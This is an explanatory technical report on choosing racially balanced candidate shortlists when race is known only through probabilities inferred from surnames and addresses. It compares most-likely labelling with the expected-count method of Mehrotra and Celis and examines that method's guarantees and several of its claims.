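# Selecting a racially balanced set of candidates when race is only inferred from names

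## Choosing a balanced shortlist when no one's race is recorded

Balanced selection means choosing a small set of people from a larger pool so that each social group holds an agreed number of places. It comes up on job portals, in university admissions and in image search, and computer scientists have written many algorithms for it. Most of these algorithms take each person's group as input, but this information is often unavailable.

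A hiring platform might have 1,000 applicants for a job and room to show an employer 100 of them. It wants 25 each of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, and it has each applicant's name and score but no record of their race. In *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Celis (2021) simulated almost exactly this case, with 1,000 surnames, 100 places and four groups. Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from their paper.

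### The selection problem

Call the number of people in the pool m and the number of places on the shortlist n. Each candidate i has a utility wᵢ, a score of zero or more for how much that person adds to the shortlist. It could be a test result or a recruiter's rating; Mehrotra and Celis used a stand-in for previous salary. Let xᵢ be 1 if the platform chooses candidate i and 0 if it does not. Without any concern for balance, the problem is:

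maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = n

Sorting the pool by score and taking the top n solves it. Because the utility of the shortlist is a plain sum, a candidate is worth the same whoever else is on the list, so a mixed list earns nothing extra for being mixed. Balance has to come in from outside, through balance constraints. These set a lower limit L and an upper limit U on the number of places for each group:

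L ≤ number of chosen candidates from the group ≤ U

In the platform's case both limits are 25 for every group. Upper limits alone would be enough, since four groups with at most 25 places each can fill 100 places only by taking 25 each. Mehrotra and Celis used only upper limits and added a parameter, α, that sets how much balance to require, from none at 0 to full balance at 1. For a group with target share t, the limit on a shortlist of n candidates is n(1 − α) + nαt. With a target of one quarter, a group can take all 100 places at α = 0, 62 at α = 0.5 (the formula gives 62.5) and 25 at α = 1.

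If the platform knew everyone's race, choosing a balanced shortlist would be almost as easy as choosing a plain one, because it could rank each group separately and take the best 25 from each. Without that knowledge, it cannot even check whether a finished shortlist meets the limits.

The target of 25 places each is a choice, and it goes by the name of equal representation: the same number of places for every group, whatever its share of the pool. The main alternative is proportional representation, which gives each group places in proportion to its share of the pool. How far the two diverge depends on who applied. Suppose the 1,000 applicants mirror the US adult population of 2010, counting only the four groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, printed the national totals in *Using publicly available information to proxy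 for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). They produce the following pool and shortlists (own calculation):

| Group | Applicants | Places, equal | Chance of a place | Places, proportional | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 684 | 25 | 3.7% | 68 | 9.9% |
| Hispanic | 145 | 25 | 17.2% | 15 | 10.3% |
| Black | 119 | 25 | 21.0% | 12 | 10.1% |
| Asian | 52 | 25 | 48.1% | 5 | 9.6% |

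Under proportional representation, about one in ten applicants from each group make the shortlist. Under equal representation, nearly half of the Asian applicants make it, compared with fewer than one in 25 of the white applicants. An employer who wants to compare several strong candidates from each group has a reason to prefer equal representation, while someone who thinks a fair shortlist should match the racial makeup of the applicant pool will prefer proportional representation.

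Equal representation can be impossible. If it requires 25 Asian candidates and the pool has only 20, no shortlist can meet it. Proportional representation depends on the racial make-up of the pool, so when nobody has recorded race, the platform must estimate its target as well as each candidate's race.

### Why race is missing, and who estimates it

Sometimes the law limits the collection of data on race. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation generally forbid lenders to ask applicants their race, with home mortgages as the main exception. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. People also decline to answer, some because they fear discrimination, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out in its survey of the field.

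Asking people to volunteer their race gives a platform limited data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race and that about 6% have done so. Those members are not a random sample. The LinkedIn team tried to correct for this statistically and found that the corrected figures showed the right direction of bias but were unreliable about its size.

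When race is not on record, organisations can estimate it from proxies such as a surname or an address. The usual method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the two. Lending supervisors adopted it early, and in 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was using it to look for racial gaps in car loans and other non-mortgage credit. That work now has less legal basis. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results alone.

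Health researchers rely on proxies just as heavily. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used self-reported race for 19% of a Massachusetts insurer's members and estimated it for the other 81% with a variant of BISG that also uses first names. Credit reports don't record race, so a credit bureau ran BISG on every borrower for *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race*. Political data firms similarly estimate voters' race. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examined a commercial file with race estimates for more than 261 million people.

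LinkedIn uses BISG to test whether its ranking systems treat racial groups alike. Osoba and colleagues note that Meta uses it too, to measure who sees its advertisements.

Most of these users want to measure something about a group, such as whether Black borrowers pay more or whether a ranking serves Hispanic members as well as others. An estimate can be wrong about many individuals and still be useful in aggregate. LinkedIn's engineers even ruled out assigning a race to any member; their system computes the probabilities on demand, encrypts them and deletes them once it has the aggregate figures. A shortlist is different because the estimate helps decide whether a particular person gets a place, so a method that is good enough for an audit may not be good enough for a shortlist.

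### From a surname to race probabilities

Race can be inferred from surnames using public data from the US Census Bureau. After each recent census, the Bureau has published the racial make-up of the people who bear each surname that occurs at least 100 times. Some names are nearly conclusive evidence of race. In the 2010 data, more than 98% of people named Xiong were Asian, more than 96% of those named Barajas were Hispanic and almost 98% of those named Yoder were white, according to the Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017). More than 87% of people named Washington were Black.

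Other surnames leave a person's race more uncertain. Smith is the most common surname in the country, and in the table from the 2000 census 73.35% of Smiths were white, 22.22% Black, 1.56% Hispanic and 0.40% Asian or Pacific Islander. The rest were American Indian or multiracial. These percentages can be read as probabilities, so a Smith about whom nothing else is known has a 22% chance of being Black. Mehrotra and Celis worked with four groups, so they dropped the two smallest categories, American Indian and multiracial, and rescaled the other four to add up to 1. For Smith that gives 75.2% white, 22.8% Black, 1.6% Hispanic and 0.4% Asian (own calculation).

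The tables differ in length, and researchers sometimes confuse them. The 2010 list has 162,253 names, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census*. Mehrotra and Celis say they use the 2010 list but give its length as 151,671 names, which matches the Census Bureau's list for 2000. The newest table, from the 2020 census, came out in April 2026. It covers 156,621 last names and, in a separate list, 53,615 first names, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*. Data on first names by race are a useful addition when names are the only information available.

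The 2000 surname list covers about 90% of the population, and the CFPB left people with unlisted names out of its analysis. A regulator studying thousands of loans can do that, but a recruiter can hardly discard an applicant for having a rare surname. A platform therefore needs a fallback, such as the average racial make-up of everyone whose name is not on the list.

### Adding the address

An address can sharpen the estimate considerably. BISG, which the health researcher Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2009, starts from the surname probabilities and updates them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

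P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of that product over all races)

The vertical bar means "given". P(place | race) is the share of a race's national population that lives in the place, not the race's share of the people living there. The division at the end only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Two hypothetical applicants are named Smith. One lives in a mostly white neighbourhood and the other in a mostly Black one, each with 1,000 adults. The neighbourhoods are invented, but the surname shares and national totals come from the CFPB's report. The calculation is this report's own and includes only four groups.

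| Group | US adults, 2010 | Smiths, by surname alone | Adults in mostly white area | Smith living there | Adults in mostly Black area | Smith living there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,444,597 | 75.2% | 850 | 89.9% | 200 | 14.0% |
| Black | 27,464,591 | 22.8% | 50 | 9.2% | 700 | 85.3% |
| Hispanic | 33,346,703 | 1.6% | 60 | 0.6% | 80 | 0.6% |
| Asian | 11,901,269 | 0.4% | 40 | 0.3% | 20 | 0.1% |

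The mostly Black area's 700 Black adults are about 25.5 out of every million Black adults in the country, and its 200 white adults are about 1.27 out of every million white adults. Multiplying these rates by the original surname shares gives 25.5 × 0.2222 = 5.66 for Black and 1.27 × 0.7335 = 0.93 for white. The Hispanic and Asian products add about 0.04 and 0.01, for a total of 6.64. Dividing 5.66 by 6.64 gives a probability of about 85% that this Smith is Black, compared with 9% for a Smith in the other neighbourhood.

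The multiplication assumes that, among people of the same race, surname has no bearing on where they live. In the CFPB's example, if Black people named Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood, the estimates for Joneses there would be inaccurate. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an analysis by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who proposed replacing the assumption with joint counts of surname and location from state voter files.

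The platform in the opening case has names but no addresses, so it could use only the surname column, where both Smiths look the same.

### Calibration

Race probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. Checking this requires data on people whose race is known. The CFPB had such data for mortgage applicants, 597 of whom had a BISG probability of being Hispanic between 50% and 60%. If those probabilities had been calibrated, about 328 of the 597 would have been Hispanic, but 279 reported being Hispanic.

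Calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful for choosing a balanced shortlist. Assigning all 1,000 applicants in the example pool the same probabilities, 68.4% white, 14.5% Hispanic, 11.9% Black and 5.2% Asian, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whom to pick. Probabilities that are calibrated for one population may also be miscalibrated for another. The surname table describes everyone the census counted, and the people who apply for a given job may be very different.

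For a shortlist, the probabilities must also be accurate given both the candidate's name and score, a condition Mehrotra and Celis include in their definition of the probabilities. Suppose 22% of the Smiths in a pool are Black, but only 10% of the high-scoring Smiths are. A platform that picks high scorers and still assigns each Smith a 22% probability of being Black will overestimate how many Black candidates it has chosen.

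### Measuring balance and cost

To compare methods, one needs a number for how balanced a shortlist is and another for what the balance cost.

For balance, Mehrotra and Celis use a fairness score they call "risk difference", although other researchers often use that term for a measure of unfairness. Divide each group's share of the shortlist by its target share. Subtract the smallest of these ratios from the largest, multiply the result by the smallest target share, and subtract that from 1:

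fairness score = 1 − (smallest target share) × (largest ratio − smallest ratio)

A score of 1 means that every group has exactly its target, and 0 is the worst possible. Under equal representation the formula becomes much simpler. With four groups every target is one quarter, so each ratio is four times the group's share, and multiplying by one quarter cancels the four:

fairness score = 1 − (largest group share − smallest group share)

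A score of 0.89, the best average any method reached in the surname experiment, means an 11-point gap between the largest and smallest group shares. On a shortlist of 100, the groups could have 31, 26, 23 and 20 people, or 33, 23, 22 and 22, because the score depends only on the largest and smallest shares when the targets are equal.

The score also depends heavily on the target, so it is nearly meaningless unless the target is stated. The proportional shortlist in the first table, with 68 white, 15 Hispanic, 12 Black and 5 Asian candidates, scores only 0.37 against an equal target. A shortlist with 25 candidates from each group is perfect against an equal target but scores 0.77 against a proportional one (own calculations).

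The platform also cannot calculate its own score, because the formula uses people's true races. Mehrotra and Celis could calculate it because they simulated the candidates. They drew each candidate's race at random from the probabilities for that surname and did not give it to the algorithms.

They measure the loss in utility with the utility ratio, which is a shortlist's utility divided by that of the shortlist chosen on utility alone. If the 100 highest scores in the pool add up to 9,000 and the scores on the balanced shortlist add up to 7,650, the ratio is 0.85, so balancing the shortlist has lowered the total score by 15%. If the scores understate what some groups can do, part of that loss isn't real.

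### Four views on what to do

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what the platform should do with its probabilities. The simplest approach is to assign each applicant their most likely race, treat that label as fact and choose the best 25 applicants under each label. Mehrotra and Celis would keep the probabilities and choose a shortlist whose members' probabilities add up to about 25 for each group. Others would keep inferred race out of the selection and use it, if at all, to check afterwards how the groups fared. Some object to choosing candidates by race at all, and would object even if the platform had an accurate record of everyone's race.

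## Balancing by each candidate's most likely race

A platform that balances by most likely race keeps a separate list of applicants for each label and fills 25 places from each list. An applicant named Smith goes on the white list, and the platform then ignores the 23% chance that this person is Black.

### The case for labels

Most fair-selection software is designed for one group per person, so a platform that gives each candidate a single label can use it unchanged. Using probabilities takes more engineering. For example, the standard formulas for measuring disparities usually take a single category for each person, so Osoba and colleagues had to generalise them before LinkedIn could use them.

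A rule based on labels is also easy to explain and check. An auditor who has the labels and scores can confirm that each group got 25 places and that the platform never chose someone over a higher-scoring person with the same label. But the audit doesn't check whether the labels match people's true races, so a shortlist can pass without being racially balanced.

Labels also distort audits that look for gaps between groups. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, worked out the distortion for two groups in one place, assuming that the probabilities are correct and that, among people of the same race, the outcome does not depend on name. Each label has an error rate, the share of people with that label who belong to the other group. The measured gap is then:

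measured gap = true gap × (1 − error rate of one label − error rate of the other)

If 20% of the Black labels and 10% of the white labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7 (own calculation).

A better argument for most-likely labels is their accuracy. Dong and colleagues proved that if the probabilities are correct, no other way of labelling people gets more individuals right on average. Using these labels can also make a shortlist much fairer. In the surname experiment by Mehrotra and Celis, the shortlist chosen on utility alone had a fairness score of 0.28, and choosing by most-likely label raised it to 0.79. The best method reached 0.89, so using labels achieved about five-sixths of that method's improvement.

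### Re-ranking with wrong labels

Some labels will be wrong, so the method is only worth using if it can tolerate errors. *Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) tested this for systems that rank people, comparing two ways of making a ranking fair. One trains a ranking model, DELTR, to give both groups similar exposure, meaning visibility near the top of the list. The other leaves the ranking model unchanged and reorders its output with DetConstSort, which gives each group at least its target share, rounded down, of the first 10 places, the first 20, or any other number from the top. This second approach is close to what the platform does when it takes the best 25 people under each label.

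The experiment tested seven strategies. Three used an ordinary ranking model with no fairness goal. One of these models did not use sex at all, one was trained with true sex and then given inferred sex, and one was trained with true sex and then given the same value for everyone. Three more strategies added the re-ranker to these models, and the seventh was DELTR. The data described law students, professional basketball players, criminal defendants and Boston Marathon runners. The team flipped the recorded sex of 0% to 100% of each group, in steps of 10 points. They used five random repeats at each level except 0% and 100%, which made 47 test sets per dataset.

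As the errors increased, DELTR's rankings became less fair in three of the four datasets, while the re-ranked lists changed little. Up to an error rate of 15–20%, the fairness methods gave men and women more equal exposure than the models that ignored fairness. Above that level, they became much less effective. But Olulana and colleagues recommend inferring the attribute over ignoring it only when the error rate is about 10% or lower.

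They also tried three online services that infer sex from names. Gender API got 90% to 96% of the test names right. Namsor made almost no mistakes but gave no answer for about 60% of people, and the team assigned all of them to the disadvantaged group. Exposure stayed fairly constant across the services for two of the re-ranked strategies. For the third, which re-ranked the model that was not given anyone's sex, exposure moved further from parity as errors increased.

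It is unclear how far these results apply to race, which has more than two categories. Race labels also have error rates near the limit. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on another race-inference model, cites a 2024 analysis by Argyle and Barber in which BISG mislabeled 15.1% of Florida voters overall and 99% of those in the "Other" category. BISG uses addresses, which the platform in the opening case does not have.

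The effect of labelling errors also depends on the target. Olulana and colleagues set each group's target to its share of the inferred labels, so errors shifted the labels and the targets together. When every man was labelled a woman and every woman a man, re-ranking the output of the model that wasn't given anyone's sex produced exactly the same list as with perfect labels. If labels are random, choosing people in proportion to them gives roughly the list that scores alone would give. If the groups score similarly, that list is already close to proportional, so the errors do little harm. But it may be far from the equal numbers the platform wants. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, however, found in 2021 that the re-ranker performed poorly with inaccurate labels.

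### When labels make a shortlist less balanced

Mehrotra and Celis simulated a pool in which balancing by label is worse than ignoring the attribute. Of the 500 candidates, 40% belong to a minority group and 60% to a majority group, and the target is a shortlist of 100 with 50 from each. Scores follow the same distribution in both groups. The chance of belonging to the minority is around 0.6 for 318 of the candidates and around 0.05 for the other 182.

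All 318 get a minority label, although about 127 of them belong to the majority. A shortlist chosen on scores alone would include about 64 people with minority labels and 36 with majority labels, so it would appear to have too many minority members. To get 50 of each label, the platform replaces 14 people who each have a 60% chance of being in the minority with 14 who each have a 5% chance. The expected number of minority members falls from 40 to about 33 (own calculation):

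scores alone: 64 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.05 ≈ 40

50 of each label: 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.05 ≈ 33

A shortlist split 40 to 60 has a fairness score of 0.80, and one split 33 to 67 has a score of 0.66. The simulation gave similar scores, averaging about 0.81 over 500 trials without constraints and below 0.7 under the strictest constraint. A second label-based method, which replaces the fixed limits with a penalty for missing the target, did just as badly. The expected-count method, which uses the probabilities directly, scored above 0.92.

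The problem is that minority labels were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for majority labels, by Mehrotra and Celis's estimate. They chose this difference to resemble the 34-point gap between the error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in a commercial program that classifies faces by gender.

The simulated pool was designed to show this failure and isn't typical of the paper's results. In the other three main simulations, balancing by label gave a fairer shortlist than ignoring the attribute. Balancing by label makes the shortlist less fair when a group appears to be above its target but is really below it. A platform can check for this beforehand by taking the shortlist that scores alone would produce, counting each group's labels and adding up each group's probabilities. In the simulated pool, the minority has 64 labels but its probabilities add up to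 40. Since the target of 50 lies between the two, balancing by label will make the shortlist less fair.

### Why labels miscount groups

The labels exaggerated the size of the minority in the simulated pool, but with real data on race they usually understate it. On the four-group figures, about 23 of every 100 people named Smith are Black, but all 100 are labelled white. The error goes the other way in the mostly Black neighbourhood described earlier, where about 85 of every 100 Smiths are Black and all 100 are labelled Black. But a small group is the most likely one for relatively few people, so the labels tend to leave out more of its members than they wrongly add.

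This happens even with calibrated probabilities. If the platform gave all 1,000 applicants in the opening example the pool's average probabilities, every one of them would get a white label, including the 316 who are not white.

Dong and colleagues proved that, with calibrated probabilities, the expected overcount of any group, as a share of the pool, cannot exceed the average probability that the model gives to races other than a person's true one. In the worst case, the overcount equals this limit. Better information about each person lowers the limit, but it reaches zero only when the model identifies everyone's race with certainty.

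They examined about 6.4 million North Carolina voters in the commercial file who had stated their race when registering. Counting by the most-likely labels gave 28.2% fewer Black voters than counting by the voters' own answers, a shortfall of about 408,000 out of 1,447,516. Of the 28.2 percentage points, 16.3 came from the probabilities, which were too low for Black voters on average, and 11.9 from turning the probabilities into labels.

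The labels also undercounted Native American voters by 32.8%, Asian voters by 20.1% and Hispanic voters by 14.9%, and overcounted white voters by 10.1%. Summing the probabilities instead overcounted Asian voters by 10.8%. The labels gave a lower share of voters of colour than the probabilities did in every state except New Mexico and Hawaii. In Hawaii, the largest group is Asian, so labelling increases that group's share.

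The problem remains even with better probabilities. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues repeated the test on public North Carolina data with BISG probabilities that were roughly calibrated for Black and white voters, and the labels still undercounted Black voters. In Florida, Chasalow and colleagues found that labeling each voter with the most likely race from BISG overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

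Black applicants whose labels are wrong are still in the pool, mostly on the white list, and some will win places there, so an undercount in the pool doesn't translate directly into an undercount on the shortlist. But the balance constraint doesn't help these applicants. With equal representation and accurate records, about 21% of the Black applicants in the opening example would get a place, compared with 3.7% of the white applicants. A Black applicant named Smith has to compete on the white list, where the chance of a place is roughly the lower rate. The Black list may also be too short. If fewer than 25 applicants have a surname for which Black is the most likely race, the platform cannot fill all its Black places.

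The people whom labels miss also differ systematically from the rest of their group. Where the estimates use addresses, Dong and colleagues found the largest distortions in heavily white counties. *STRATA* cites a similar finding by Argyle and Barber that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

### Other ways to assign labels

Dong and colleagues compared most-likely labels with three alternatives:

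- A threshold rule labels only people whose highest probability reaches some level, such as 80%, and leaves everyone else without a label.
- Random labelling draws each person's label from their own probabilities, so a Smith has about a 23% chance of getting a Black label.
- Joint labelling assigns all the labels together. It makes each group's total match the sum of its probabilities and, within that limit, gets as many individuals right as possible. Of 100 Smiths considered alone, about 23 would get a Black label.

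The North Carolina results are below. The miscount is the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between each group's share of the labels and its self-reported share.

| Rule | Voters with a label | Correct labels | Miscount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely race | 100% | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| 80% threshold | 67.9% | 92.8% | 35.2 points |
| Random | 100% | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Joint | 100% | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

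Joint labelling seems the best of the four for describing a population. It halves the miscount and lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. The remaining 7.4 points of miscount come from errors in the probabilities, which no labelling rule of this kind can correct. The tradeoff was less favourable on the public data. With BISG probabilities, joint labelling reduced the miscount from 21.0 to 6.1 points but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 75.1%. With a second set of probabilities, which gave too little weight to white voters, it increased the miscount from 8.2 to 14.4 points.

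Matching the racial make-up of the pool does not balance the 100 people a selector chooses from it. The next table applies each rule to Mehrotra and Celis's simulated pool, where the target is 50 minority members. It treats the two probabilities as exactly 0.6 and 0.05 (own calculation).

| Rule | Chosen from the 318 likelier minority members | Chosen from the other 182 | Expected minority members |
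|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 64 | 36 | 40 |
| 50 of each most-likely label | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 50 of each random label | 69 | 31 | 43 |
| 50 of each joint label | 70 | 30 | 43 |
| Equal expected numbers | 82 | 18 | 50 |

The table omits the 80% threshold because no one in the pool has an 80% chance of being in the minority. No one gets a minority label, so the platform cannot fill those 50 places. Thresholds work better when many names are strong evidence of race. If everyone chosen under a label has at least an 80% chance of belonging to that group, a shortlist with 25 people under each label will have an expected count of at least 20 for every group. But in North Carolina the rule left 32.1% of voters without a label. A recruiter who used it would have to exclude applicants with uninformative names or find another rule for choosing among them.

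Random and joint labels both do better here than most-likely labels or ignoring race, but they still leave the minority about seven places short. Only about 60% of the people labeled as minority belong to the minority, and the minority members chosen from the majority list only partly make up for this. Both rules can also put two Smiths with the same score and no other information about their race on different lists, where one may be several times as likely as the other to get a place. This matters little when counting voters, but it would be hard to justify to an applicant who missed out.

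Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly unless a task requires labels. Choosing a shortlist does not require labels, since the platform can add up probabilities as easily as it can count labels. If its software accepts only labels, the most useful change is to adjust the number of places for each label to allow for how often that label is wrong. In the simulated pool, that means asking for 82 people with minority labels and 18 with majority labels. Mehrotra and Celis tested such a method, which uses only each label's average reliability. It scored above 0.92 in the simulated pool and 0.84 in the surname experiment, where uncorrected labels had scored 0.79.

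## Balancing the expected number from each group

Converting each candidate's race probabilities into a single label discards information before the selection begins. The expected-count method, which Mehrotra and Celis proposed in 2021, uses the probabilities directly. It applies the balance constraints to each group's expected count, which is the sum of the chosen candidates' probabilities of belonging to that group.

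### The ideal program and its substitute

If the platform knew everyone's race, it would choose the shortlist with the highest utility that includes between L(g) and U(g) true members of each group g. The method starts from this problem, which Mehrotra and Celis call the target program ("program" is the mathematical term for a constrained optimisation problem).

The platform cannot apply these limits, because it does not know who belongs to g. Write q(i, g) for the probability that candidate i does, and let xᵢ again be 1 for a chosen candidate and 0 for anyone else. The "denoised" program leaves everything else alone and replaces the true count with the expected count:

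L(g) − δn ≤ q(1, g)x₁ + q(2, g)x₂ + … + q(m, g)xₘ ≤ U(g) + δn

The platform chooses δ, a small number that sets how far the expected count may fall outside the limits. On a shortlist of 100 with a target of 25 per group, δ = 0.05 allows an expected count from 20 to 30.

This slack is needed because the true count varies around the expected one, so strict limits on expected counts can rule out good shortlists for trivial reasons. Suppose two groups may each have at most 50 places, and every strong candidate has a 51% chance of belonging to the first. A shortlist of 100 strong candidates has an expected count of 51 from that group and breaks the limit, although the true count would be 50 or lower about 46% of the time (own calculation). A follow-up on ranked lists, *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022), gives much worse cases, in which strict expected limits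 allow only rankings with no utility, while useful rankings come close to meeting the true limits.

The denoised program is still hard to solve exactly because each candidate must be either in or out. The algorithm therefore lets xᵢ take any value from 0 to 1. Standard software routinely solves this "linear relaxation", even with many thousands of candidates. The algorithm takes a solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, which ensures that few of the xᵢ are fractional, and then rounds those up to 1, selecting those candidates.

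### Solving the two-type pool

The simulated pool from the previous section shows the method at work. It has 318 candidates with a 0.6 chance of belonging to the minority and 182 with a 0.05 chance, and the target is 50 minority members among 100. If the platform takes a candidates from the first type and 100 − a from the second, then with δ = 0 it needs:

0.6a + 0.05(100 − a) = 50

The solution is a = 81.8. In the relaxation, 81 candidates of the first type and 18 of the second get whole places. One more candidate of the first type gets about 0.82 of a place, and one more of the second gets the remaining 0.18. Rounding both up gives a shortlist of 101, with 82 candidates of the first type, 19 of the second and an expected minority count of 50.2. A platform with exactly 100 places would take 82 of the first type and 18 of the second, for an expected minority count of 50.1.

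Any slack changes the answer. Scores in this pool are unrelated to group, so the best-scoring shortlist has only about 40 minority members, and moving from 40 towards 50 lowers utility. A program that maximises utility therefore ends up at the loosened limit. The next table shows the results for three values of δ, assuming that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 (own calculation).

| δ | Lowest expected minority count allowed | Chosen from the 0.6 type | Chosen from the 0.05 type | Utility ratio |
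|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 82 | 18 | 0.984 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 73 | 27 | 0.996 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 64 | 36 | 1.000 |

At δ = 0.10 the balance constraint has no effect, and the method returns the same shortlist as selecting by scores alone. At δ = 0 it reaches balance in expectation and loses less than 2% of the utility. The loss is this small because the two groups have the same distribution of scores and there are plenty of candidates of the first type.

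### The guarantee

The main theorem in Mehrotra and Celis concerns the shortlist that the algorithm returns when there are p groups. It states that with probability at least

1 − 4p·exp(−δ²n/3)

all of the following hold:

- The shortlist's utility is at least as high as that of the best solution to the target program.
- The shortlist has at most p people too many.
- Each group's true count is outside its limits by at most p + 2δn.

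Here exp(−δ²n/3) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −δ²n/3. It shrinks very quickly as the shortlist grows, but for a shortlist of 100 the bound on the failure probability is above 1 for every δ in the table, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size.

The proof considers a shortlist fixed before anyone's race is known. The number of its members who belong to a given group is a sum of yes-or-no outcomes, which the model assumes are independent. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such sums, implies that this count exceeds its expected value by more than δn with probability at most exp(−δ²n/3). The same bound holds for a shortfall of that size. Adding these bounds over all p groups shows that the probability that any group's count is off by more than δn is at most 2p·exp(−δ²n/3). The denoised program keeps expected counts within δn of the limits, and true counts are very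 likely to be within δn of the expected ones, which together give the 2δn in the theorem.

The remaining p comes from rounding. The relaxation has m unknowns, one per candidate, and at a corner of the allowed region at least m independent constraints must hold with equality. One of these can be the total number of places. Each group can add one more, since an expected count cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once unless the two are the same. At most p of these p + 1 equalities are independent, because each candidate's group probabilities add up to 1, so fixing the expected count of every group also fixes the total. At least m − p equalities must therefore come from the bounds 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, and each of those makes one candidate either fully in or fully out, so at most p candidates are left with part of a place.

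Rounding these candidates up adds at most p people to the shortlist and at most p to any group's count. It cannot lower the utility, since no score is negative. The shortlist actually grows by at most p − 1, because the total number of places is a whole number and so the fractional parts must add up to at least one (own calculation). A platform that balances four groups and wants 100 people would get at most 103.

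The same fact about corners underlies algorithms for the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a capacity. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack* (Bringmann, Kulik and Węgrzycki, 2026) explains that the older algorithms discard the fractional items because a knapsack cannot be overfilled. A recruiter with a strict limit of 100 candidates has a similar problem. In their simulations, Mehrotra and Celis mainly used random rounding, which always fills exactly n places, and they report similar results from rounding up.

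The theorem extends to several attributes at once. With four racial groups and two sexes, the permitted excess becomes 1 + (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 5 people. The limits apply to race and sex separately, so a shortlist could have 25 Black candidates and 50 women but very few Black women. Preventing that requires separate limits and probabilities for each combination of race and sex.

Mehrotra and Celis overstate one extension of the theorem when they remark that the algorithm can be made to respect every lower limit on true counts with the theorem's other terms unchanged. This cannot hold when the lower limits add up to the size of the shortlist. Suppose a very large pool has two groups, every candidate has an even chance of belonging to either, and each group must get at least 500,000 of 1,000,000 places. Even with the two extra people the theorem allows, both groups reach 500,000 only if the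 split is almost exactly even. The chance of that is about 1 in 400 (own calculation), whichever candidates the platform chooses.

### Why the method settles for an approximate answer

The algorithm may violate the limits by up to p because meeting them exactly is computationally hard. With two or more groups, deciding whether any shortlist satisfies the denoised program is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

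Mehrotra and Celis prove this by reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly t. They turn each number a into a candidate with an a/t chance of belonging to the first group, and add enough candidates with no chance of belonging to it. They then cap the expected count at 1 for the first group and n − 1 for the second. The two expected counts always add up to n, the size of the shortlist, so each must equal its limit. A valid shortlist therefore exists only if some of the original numbers add up to t.

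Their next result, that the program is "APX-hard" for three or more groups, needs a correction. APX-hardness would mean that, unless P = NP, there is some level of accuracy that no fast algorithm can reach. The proof assumes that knapsack problems with two or more capacities are APX-hard. But Bringmann and colleagues describe algorithms dating back to the 1970s that come as close to the optimum as one likes, in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy and any fixed number of capacities. According to *Knapsack Problems* (2016), such algorithms are ruled out only when the number of capacities can grow without limit, and then only if P ≠ NP. So the argument does not cover four racial groups. The error matters little, because the subset-sum result already rules out any fast algorithm that always finds a shortlist within the exact limits, let alone a good one.

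A third result is that the problem remains hard when the number of attributes grows with the number of candidates, even if every limit can be missed by a constant number of places. A recruiter balancing race, or race and sex, has only one or two attributes, so rounding puts the selection off by at most a few places.

### The utility claim

The theorem first guarantees that the method's shortlist will almost certainly be worth at least as much as the ideal shortlist, the one chosen by someone who knows everyone's race. This is because the ideal shortlist very probably satisfies the denoised program's constraints too, and the program's best solution is worth at least as much as any other shortlist that satisfies them.

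Mehrotra and Celis apply their result on counts to the ideal shortlist to show that it satisfies the denoised program. But that result only covers a shortlist fixed before anyone's race is known. The ideal shortlist's members are chosen partly because of their true race, so its true counts can be far from the expected ones.

Suppose each of 1,000,000 candidates has a 0.15 chance of being Black, whatever their score, and there are 25,000 places for Black candidates and 75,000 for everyone else. The pool will contain about 150,000 Black candidates, so someone who knew the candidates' races could easily fill both quotas. But the expected number of Black candidates among any 100,000 is 15,000, and with δ = 0.05 the denoised program requires at least 20,000. Neither the program nor its relaxation has a solution, although the theorem's formula gives the chance of such a failure as less than 1 in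 10³⁵ (own calculation).

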